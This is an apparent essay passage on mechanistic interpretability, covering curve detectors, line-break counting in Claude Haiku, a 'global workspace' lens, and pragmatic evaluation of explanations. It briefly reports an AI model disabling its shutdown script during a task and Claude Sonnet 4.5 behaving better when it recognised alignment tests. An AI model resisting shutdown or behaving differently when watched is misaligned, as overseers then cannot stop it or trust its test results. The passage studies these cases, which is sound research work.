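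The last difference is that researchers have far better access to a trained network than to a retina. In the case of the missing flash, they had a model that made the right prediction, and they had to go back to the retina to discover that the model's mechanism was wrong. In a trained network, they can remove any candidate part or replace its activity, then rerun the same input within seconds. This complete access makes it reasonable to ask for an algorithm that matches the network's internal steps, while physiologists often have to settle for one that predicts the output. But access alone doesn't reveal the algorithm, as neuroscientists found when they tried their own methods on a microprocessor whose every connection they could inspect.

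## Whether success in early layers carries over to later ones

The most detailed explanations in interpretability describe the first few layers of an image classifier. These explanations are a good sign for the rest of the network only if the early layers are typical of it, and there are reasons to think those layers are the easiest to explain.

### Why the first layers are easier

First-layer weights are easy to interpret because they connect directly to pixels. In deeper layers, researchers interpret a unit through units they have already interpreted, so mistakes can build up. If each interpretation were right 95% of the time and depended on the one before, a chain of ten would be right only about 60% of the time.

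An early unit can respond only to what falls within its small receptive field. Each kernel widens the field by the kernel's width minus one, multiplied by the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in its input. In InceptionV1's seventh layer that distance is 16 pixels, so a 5-by-5 kernel adds 4 × 16 = 64 pixels. This takes the widest fields from 171 pixels to 235, which is wider than the 224-pixel image. Some units in this layer could therefore respond to almost anything in the picture, including the background, while a fifth-layer unit responds to a patch at most 91 pixels wide.

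Researchers can also draw curves to specification. They can't do this for dog faces, because nobody has a complete list of the ways dog faces vary. Finally, an early unit is only a few steps from the pixels, which helped Olah's team follow the weights from Gabor filters to curves. Meister made a similar point when he contrasted the retina with the middle of the brain.

The last layers share one of these advantages, because their outputs are labels or words that people understand, but the middle layers are far from both the input and the output.

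### Deeper in image classifiers

Polysemantic neurons made the later layers of InceptionV1 hard to study one neuron at a time. Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on the sixth to tenth layers, using about a billion activations for each, and found many recognisable features. In the branch with 5-by-5 filters, the sixth layer has features for complex geometric shapes, the seventh for animals in a certain pose or part of the picture, and the ninth and tenth for particular kinds of dog. Colour features in the ninth layer are mostly in a branch with 1-by-1 filters.

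Bozoukov traced a circuit across three layers by removing the activity most closely related to a feature, finding which activity in the next layer changed most, and matching that activity to a feature there. Features for left-facing and right-facing animals in the seventh layer led to one for animal faces in the eighth. That feature led to others for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs in the ninth. About 40% of the animal-face feature lies in the 5-by-5 branch, which supplies only an eighth of the layer's channels.

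These results show that SAEs can find plausible features well beyond the early layers, but not that researchers can explain those features as thoroughly as curve detectors. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full catalogue, and often needed photographs to interpret the feature visualisations in these layers because they were so abstract. A feature labelled "animal facing left" might therefore respond to something that merely appears alongside such animals. Nobody has rebuilt one of these features by hand, and the circuit shows which features affect which others, but not how one is calculated from another.

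In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) studied the output end of AlexNet, which has 1,000 categories. They scored the network's connections by their contribution to each category's output and removed the lowest-scoring ones, leaving a circuit for each category. The median circuit needed only 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on their measure of accuracy. But AlexNet has about 60 million weights, and 5% of that would still be three million.

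A larger circuit, with a median of 13.3% of the connections, typically achieved 188% of the full network's score. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network needs inhibition to settle competition between pathways. If so, the best-scoring circuit leaves out part of what the network does, and a high score is poor evidence that an explanation is complete.

### Putting tokens together

Language models receive text as integer tokens, and a rare word may be split into several of them, so one of the network's first tasks is to join tokens into words and phrases. Researchers call this detokenization, and it is the closest equivalent in a language model to an early stage of vision.

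Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, uses the name Michael Jordan as an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses to an Anthropic study. At "Jordan", the model combines two pieces of information, that the current token is "Jordan" and that the previous one is "Michael". Attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, can supply the second piece. If each piece counts as 1, a unit that adds them, subtracts 1.5 and activates only if the result is positive will respond to the full name but not to either half alone. Later layers can then use the unit's output to look up stored facts, such as "basketball" and "Chicago".

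A curve detector and a language model joining tokens both add up neighbouring pieces. Geometry determines which edges form a curve, but nothing about the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball, so the language model has to memorise the connection. Researchers may be able to explain how the model joins the tokens but still have no short rule for what it looks up next.

### How a language model keeps track of a line

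Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a different perceptual task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. To predict the line breaks, a model must track how many characters the line already contains, although its input consists of tokens. In one prompt, the maximum was 50 characters and the line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters including the space and full stop, so the model had to start a new line.

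The researchers could generate as many examples as they wanted by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and putting them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability.

The researchers first tried to read chosen quantities from the activations and to swap activity between runs. This went poorly because they didn't know which quantities the model represented. They made progress with a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of these features respond to the number of characters in the line so far, each over its own range. For example, one is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises.

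Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to curve detectors, because both divide a continuous quantity into overlapping ranges. They also found a continuous description, in which the average activity for each count from 1 to 150 lies along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the curve's variance. Dictionaries of different sizes divided this curve into very similar ranges, although some features split according to the width of the line. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't always divide a continuous quantity more finely, although the case of curve orientation might suggest that it does.

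Two interventions showed that the model uses this representation. Removing the six dimensions seriously damaged the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activity for a count of 42 characters with the average for a different count changed whether the model predicted a break. This kind of evidence is still missing for the curve block in InceptionV1.

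A simplified version of the geometry shows how the model can detect the end of a line. Place the count c at an angle αc on a circle, and the line width w at an angle αw. An attention head can rotate the count by αd and then compare it with the width by multiplying their coordinates and adding the products:

cos α(c + d) · cos αw + sin α(c + d) · sin αw = cos α(w − c − d)

The result is largest when d characters remain, or w − c = d. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the comparison would give a multiple of c · w, which has no peak near the end of the line of text.

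A plain circle barely separates nearby counts. With α = 2° and d = 8, the score is 1 when eight characters remain and 0.98 when 13 remain. The extra dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, which separates nearby counts better. Haiku also has several heads that make this comparison with different offsets. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two.

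Several heads also work together to produce the character count. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last break, at about four characters per token, and corrects it when the tokens are unusually long or short. At about 90% of the network's depth, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, the score from this boundary would rank a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

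The explanation also led to a prediction that could easily have failed. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in lists of code changes. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt, where it had no meaning, it disrupted the predicted line break. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the ones that substantially disrupted the line break were mostly related to code or used as separators.

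This is good evidence that detailed explanation can extend beyond image classifiers and, for one task, almost to the output. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) later looked for the same representation in four families of open models. Their company, T-Tech, reports that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

But line breaking is a favourable case. Gurnee and colleagues chose it partly because models do it well and researchers can easily vary the input. They described the numerical steps geometrically but relied on separate features for the steps that involve meaning. A variable's depth in the network may therefore matter less than whether researchers can measure it.

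### A shared workspace in the middle layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies deeper representations, starting from global workspace theory in neuroscience. The theory holds that many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness, while a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it and people can report it. The researchers looked for representations with a similar role in Anthropic's Claude models. They took no position on whether the models have subjective experience.

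Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the output and works backwards. It measures how a small change in the activity h of layer ℓ at position t affects the final layer at that position and later ones, then averages over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,  where t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a layer's activity by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that this activity tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

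In one test, researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The representations found with the lens never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activity.

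In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readouts were mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack such representations or whether the lens fails so far from the output. An experiment without the lens suggests that something does change around that depth. When the researchers fed in mixtures of two country names, the activity in early layers varied smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the network's depth it settled near one country or the other.

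The researchers also returned to the line-breaking task. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties made no difference. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use a count without putting it in the workspace, and someone who studied only the workspace would miss how it breaks lines.

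The theory gives a reason for having shared representations, which belongs to Marr's computational level, and the lens identifies some of them, which belongs to his algorithmic level. Neither explains many of the steps in the computation. In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda reports reproducing the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but says the lens finds variables and reveals little about how the model computes them. The line-breaking study explains much more of the procedure, though for a much narrower task.

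Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels and clear differences between Claude and the brain. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on dedicated neurons with long connections and on recurrent activity to sustain it. In Claude, the same units carry workspace content and everything else. The two systems could therefore perform the same function with different implementations, which limits how much methods for finding the workspace in brains can help in networks.

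### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. They simulated the chip transistor by transistor and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports disabling a chip's transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game from starting but left the other two working. These transistors perform basic operations that aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. Some transistors also switched more often at certain levels of screen brightness, although their function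 isn't to detect brightness.

Other analyses found real but limited structure. One method, which reduces many signals to a few shared patterns, found patterns related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory. None of the analyses revealed an engineer's explanation of the chip, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form registers and adders, and these carry out a program's instructions.

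The study gives strong reason not to infer a part's function only from what activates it or what fails when it is removed. It is weaker evidence against the work on curve detectors, where the researchers also read the weights and rebuilt the mechanism. The chip also differs from InceptionV1 because a game's instructions are held in memory rather than in the wiring, whereas training stores what the classifier has learned in its weights. Language models are more like the chip in this respect, since the prompt can change which computation they perform.

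### The argument from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop expecting to explain large models from their smallest parts. A complex system has a huge number of components joined by many weak, nonlinear connections, and has properties that the components lack. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracing molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph. If someone could, they say, engineers could probably make the model far smaller. Short explanations also tend to omit rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

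They support this with a list of disappointing results. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but on a different dataset it seemed to respond to another. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components explained less of the model's performance. DeepMind later gave SAEs lower priority, after the SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

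Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. They call this top-down, but it studies representations at a coarser level of abstraction and doesn't start from Marr's computational level.

Mechanistic researchers can reply that they usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. The account of line breaking is short, and it doesn't need to compress everything else in Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues concede that describing a computation through many separate features imposes a "complexity tax", but they still consider any true and understandable description an achievement. They also found the simpler, higher-level geometric description only after using the features to work out where to look.

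Lillicrap and Kording's point about gases also weakens the comparison with weather, since a network's units, unlike molecules, aren't interchangeable. A coarse description of a network may therefore fail in untested cases. The objection about rare cases applies to these descriptions too, since they leave out detail.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that success on small or convenient examples doesn't show that the same methods will work throughout a large model. But showing that coarser descriptions would do better on the same tasks requires a direct comparison, which their list of failures doesn't provide.

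### A test of carry-over

Researchers could choose computations at random, from ordinary text or from the features of InceptionV1's tenth layer, before knowing which ones are easy to explain. For each, they would propose an algorithm using one set of inputs and test it on others, including inputs in a new format. They would check the algorithm's intermediate steps with interchange interventions, limiting how complex the matching between algorithm and network can be and using a network with random weights as a control. The hardest test would be to replace the relevant part of the network with a hand-built version and measure how much performance drops.

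Success in early layers would carry over to later ones if short algorithms passed these tests for a large share of the sample and their length did not rise steeply with depth. It would not carry over if most of the algorithms worked only on the inputs used to find them, or had to become almost as long as the weights to predict anything new.

For the spider prompt, researchers have found the intermediate variable, "spider", but they still need to explain how the model gets from webs to "spider" and from "spider" to 8. The second step may be a memorised fact, so an accurate description of many such steps could be a long list.

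A failure in the deeper layers would support Hendrycks and Hiscott only if a coarser description predicted the same new cases better. If neither kind of description worked, those layers might be Type 2 systems in Marr's sense, with no description simpler than the interactions themselves.

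## Choosing a level for a given purpose

Someone who wants to make a model more honest may need a different level of description from someone who wants to know how it counts characters. If so, each user could pick the level that suits the job, and interpretability would have no single right target.

### Who is asking

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, considers many kinds of explanation equally legitimate, but not equally useful to everyone. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which says that a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person doesn't know everything relevant to explaining it. The same network can therefore be opaque to one person and transparent to another.

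Zednik's main example is a network that helps a bank estimate whether loan applicants will repay. Bank tellers need to know which inputs it takes, in which format, and what comes out. The employee who approves loans has to interpret an output such as 0.794 as a high financial risk. Applicants want to know which facts about them led to a refusal, and regulators want to know whether the network associates a foreign place of birth with risk. He classes all of these as questions about what the system does or why, which belong to Marr's computational level. Engineers need to know which intermediate states to change, so they ask how the system works, which is a question at the algorithmic level.

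Zednik's implementation level covers where in the hardware the program runs. That location matters to investigators who need to recover data from a crashed self-driving car, or to people who want to know which country stores their records. He allows that one can explain how a network works by citing its weights, but considers this rarely useful.

The scheme makes the computational level look easier to reach than it is. Zednik says that many users need to look at the environment, not inside the system. But a regulator who sees that applicants born abroad get worse scores can't tell from that whether the network uses their birthplace or something correlated with it, such as their address. Zednik retells a well-known and probably untrue story about a network that correctly separated photographs of friendly and enemy tanks, but relied on the weather, because the friendly tanks were photographed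 on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one. He suggests that a heatmap, which marks the pixels with the most influence on the output, would have exposed the mistake. One method calculates heatmaps from the network's activations and weights. Answering a question at the computational level may therefore require evidence from inside the network, as those who want each level to constrain the others would expect.

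Zednik's roles are also too broad to determine the right level for interpretability researchers, most of whom would count as engineers or examiners. An engineer who wants to forecast failures needs a different description from an engineer who wants to correct one, though both have the same role.

### Judging methods by a concrete task

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now starts each focused project from a real goal, which it calls a North Star. It then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

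When Anthropic researchers ran their existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. The researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, a technique known as steering, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They could do this without explaining how the model recognises a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses this case as a motivating example to argue that interpretability researchers should ground their work in tasks of this kind.

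The team had learned the value of such tasks from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, nobody knew what a lower error implied about what the method could do. Concrete tasks were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. Autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for.

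Sometimes the easiest method doesn't involve the network's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the problems or the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This answered their question about whether the behaviour was a sign of misalignment, so they investigated no further.

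This programme takes no side between Marr's levels. It favours the simplest method that does the job, whatever kind of description the method provides.

### Passing the task with a wrong description

A method can perform well on a task without describing the network correctly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects to judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric and calls the approach "quietly broken".

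Steering results can also have more than one explanation. If subtracting a direction from a model's activations makes it behave worse in tests, the direction may represent the model's recognition that it is being tested, or the subtraction may have disrupted something else. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size helps to distinguish these explanations.

Explanations that researchers propose for their own sake can fail in the same way. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two studies that each gave an apparently valid mechanistic explanation of the same model, but the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

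The DeepMind team accepts this danger and recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxy tasks. They should ask how a method could succeed at the task without advancing the research goal, test on different data, and change the task when success no longer indicates progress toward that goal. The team also replies that a task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. When a project aims to explain something, the task can be to make a prediction that could turn out false.

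I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the pragmatic programme more like the one it replaced. Predicting what happens when someone changes an intermediate step, across a wide range of trials, requires a roughly correct account of the steps, whereas a much poorer description may be enough to make one model stop recognising one set of tests. Usefulness can therefore guide the choice of level only once researchers have said what counts as success and for which inputs.

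A commenter on the post also worried that a demand for concrete tasks may discourage important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have named the applications of their theories in advance. The team concedes this might be true and wants part of the field to keep doing undirected research. It also suggests that exploratory projects check for results after about two weeks, which would have been a very short deadline for the work on curve detectors.

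### Four tests of a description

Prediction is the most general test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate an explanation's accuracy, P(x_T | E), which is the probability that explanation E gives to the data available when it was proposed, from its fruitfulness, P(x_I | E), which is the probability it gives to data not yet seen. The new data can be more of the same, such as another batch of photographs, or cases chosen to try to refute the explanation. A description of a curve detector that predicts its responses to black drawings on white should also be tested on coloured and textured ones.

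Researchers can rescue almost any description by adding exceptions after it fails. To discourage this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and define a score for it:

hv(E) = log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Suppose both terms are measured in bits, and adding "except the rims of cups" to the label "curve detector" increases k(E) by 20 bits. The exception is worth including if it improves the fit by 50 bits, but not if it improves it by 5.

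In a replacement test, researchers replace part of the network with a working version of the description. They need to compare the result with the network's performance without that part. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate, falls to 70% without its curve detectors and reaches 85% with hand-built ones. The hand-built detectors restore 15 of the 20 lost percentage points, or 75% of the loss. Reporting that the classifier kept 94% of its accuracy would be misleading, since it kept 78% with no curve detectors. The other weights must stay fixed so that they can't adapt to a wrong description. In actual experiments so far, hand-built curve detectors have matched InceptionV1's responses to drawings, which is an easier test.

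An intervention changes one part of a network to see whether the rest responds as the description predicts. Zednik's example is a program that generates pictures of churches. Researchers found units associated with trees, and when they switched these units off, the trees disappeared but the pictures weren't spoiled. Switching off the units that produced unwanted textures improved the pictures, so the description of what those units did was good enough to repair the program.

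Reading a quantity from the activations is weaker evidence. Zednik describes a study of networks that evaluate sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), one symbol at a time. A network that works out the brackets first should hold −1 after the 3, while one that keeps a running total should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. The researchers trained a second network to read these values from the first, and the readings fitted the running total better. This doesn't show that the network used the total. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for calling a pattern of activity a representation of some property. The pattern must carry information about the property, which is all that reading a value tests. The network must also use that information, and changing the pattern must be able to make the network treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it.

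If a finding recurs in a second network, it doesn't depend on the accidents of one training run. Researchers should use the same procedure on both networks, with a random-weight network as a control. A match doesn't prove the description right, because a faulty method could misdescribe both networks in the same way. Since the evidence often fits several descriptions, combining these tests is safer than relying on one.

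### Levels and tests for five purposes

The table gives the least demanding level likely to serve each purpose. A description can fail because it is at the wrong level or because it is inaccurate, so the last column lists signs that a different level is needed, not just a better description at the same level.

| Purpose | Level needed | Test that the description is good enough | Sign that the level was wrong |
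|---|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | Computational for familiar kinds of input; algorithmic for unfamiliar ones | Prediction on held-out inputs, some in a new format | Errors follow a regular pattern that the theory of the task doesn't predict |
| Find the cause of an error | Algorithmic | Intervention: restoring the suspected step removes the error, and a control change doesn't | The faulty step is clear, but nobody can say which units or weights cause the fault |
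| Edit the model | Implementation, with enough of the algorithm to foresee side effects | Intervention: the target behaviour changes in new contexts and other behaviour doesn't | The edit works in one format only, or damages unrelated behaviour |
| Transfer a finding to another model | Algorithmic | Recurrence of the same steps in a second network, confirmed by intervention | The description depends on particular units that have no counterpart |
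| Argue that a behaviour is absent | Algorithmic for all relevant inputs, with an implementation-level limit on everything left out | Replacement, combined with a deliberate search for counterexamples | The parts left out could produce the behaviour by themselves |

Computational-level theories apply to the widest range of systems, but they give us expectations about a new network more than findings. Efficient coding, for example, predicts edge filters but not what later layers do with them. At the other extreme, a list of InceptionV1's weights is almost useless for understanding another network. InceptionV1's procedure for building curves from smaller pieces is more useful, because researchers can look for the same steps in another network's units.

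Arguing that a behaviour is absent is the most demanding purpose. If a model never shows the behaviour in n independent tests, drawn from the same kinds of input as real use, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, and Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% shows that this assumption can fail badly.

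A description of the network's internals could in principle show that a dangerous behaviour is absent, but only if it covers every route to that behaviour. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda doesn't see a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. If Nanda is right, interpretability can add evidence that the behaviour is absent but can't establish it alone.

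### Which purposes need a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four criteria for calling an explanation mechanistic. It must be model-level, that is, about the network itself and not the surrounding system of prompts, tools and sampling methods. It must be ontic, so the things it mentions must exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, following a chain of causes from beginning to end without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, making predictions that a test could refute.

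These criteria exclude what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call telic explanations, which explain something by its purpose (for example, the heart exists to pump blood). Marr's "why" is largely telic. Efficient coding isn't a mechanistic explanation of the filters in InceptionV1, though it may be true and illuminating. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't intend the label as a value judgement, and they expect other kinds of explanation to be useful too.

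Of the four, prediction seems to require only falsifiability. The explanation of why Gemini disabled its shutdown script wasn't model-level, because it came from the model's written reasoning, but it correctly predicted the effect of a clearer prompt. Finding the cause of an error inside a network requires identifying real parts and tracing the causal chain at least from the fault to the wrong answer. An edit also needs real parts to act on, though edits such as steering can succeed while much of the chain remains unknown. To transfer a finding to a second network, researchers need to know the causal steps and confirm that the corresponding parts exist there.

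All four criteria are necessary for an argument for absence, but they are not sufficient. They don't require an explanation to be complete. A model that is harmless by itself may also behave differently with tools or alongside other models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that model-level explanations may not be enough for such systems.

The purpose also determines how precise an explanation has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour needs a much more precise one.

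### An invented case: blurred photographs

The same complaint about a network can lead to different fixes, depending on the level at which people understand it. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss the complaint that an agent trained to play Atari games doesn't really know what a ball or a paddle is. At the computational level, the reply is that the agent's goal was to score points, so developers who want it to recognise objects should make that part of the goal. At the implementation level, the complaint is about the convolutional network that processes the screen, and the fix is to use a different kind of network.

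In a hypothetical example, a classifier trained on sharp photographs is right 90% of the time on sharp images but only 60% on blurred ones. Its engineers suspect the early layers, which contain fine and coarse edge filters.

A computational account begins with what blur does to images. If an edge filter is the derivative of a Gaussian of width s, and the blur is a Gaussian of width b, the filter's peak response to an edge is multiplied by

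s / √(s² + b²)

With a blur of 2 pixels, a fine filter of width 1 keeps 45% of its response, while a coarse filter of width 4 keeps 89%. A system designed for blurred images should therefore rely more on coarse edges, but nothing in the training data rewarded this. The suggested fix is to add blurred photographs to the training set. The analysis takes an afternoon. To establish that the missing photographs are the cause, the engineers would train one copy with them and one without, then compare the two on new photographs from a real camera. This would mainly take computing time.

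For an algorithmic account, the engineers have to find out which step fails. They blur sharp photographs to make pairs that differ only in blur, run the network on both versions, and copy only the fine-edge activity from the sharp run into the blurred one. Accuracy rises from 60% to 84%, whereas copying the same number of randomly chosen first-layer units raises it to 63%. Copying the whole first layer would be useless, because everything later depends on it and the network would give its answer for the sharp image. The same is true of any other complete layer in a network without connections that skip layers.

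This result supports the suspicion that the network builds its curves and other shapes mainly from fine edges and makes little use of coarse ones. The suggested repair is to keep the edge filters and retrain the next few layers on blurred images, so they learn to use coarse edges too. Reaching this point could take weeks, mostly to work out which activity carries fine edges and to run controls.

An implementation account might trace the failure to thresholds. Suppose each edge unit computes 1 for a sharp edge, then subtracts a threshold of 0.5 and outputs 0.5. For a blurred edge, a fine unit computes only 0.45, which is below the threshold, so it outputs 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would raise that output to 0.25. But it would also raise the output for a sharp edge to 0.8, and later layers, whose weights suit the old values, might make new mistakes on sharp images. The engineers can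 look up the thresholds in minutes, but they would have to test each change for side effects.

All three accounts could be true together, but the engineers could test whether the thresholds matter by reducing the contrast of sharp photographs to 45%. If thresholds explain the failure, accuracy should fall at least as far as it did with blur, because the coarse units would stop activating too. The lack of blurred photographs in training gives no reason to expect this drop, since a faint image can still contain all its fine detail.

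Engineers who only want the classifier to work should try the extra training photographs first. If the network is already installed in cameras that can't store new weights but allow a few adjustments, changing the thresholds may be the only option. The algorithmic account is worth the effort if a customer asks which other conditions will cause errors. It predicts errors when anything weakens fine edges, such as heavy image compression or a wet lens, and the engineers can check this on photographs they haven't used before.
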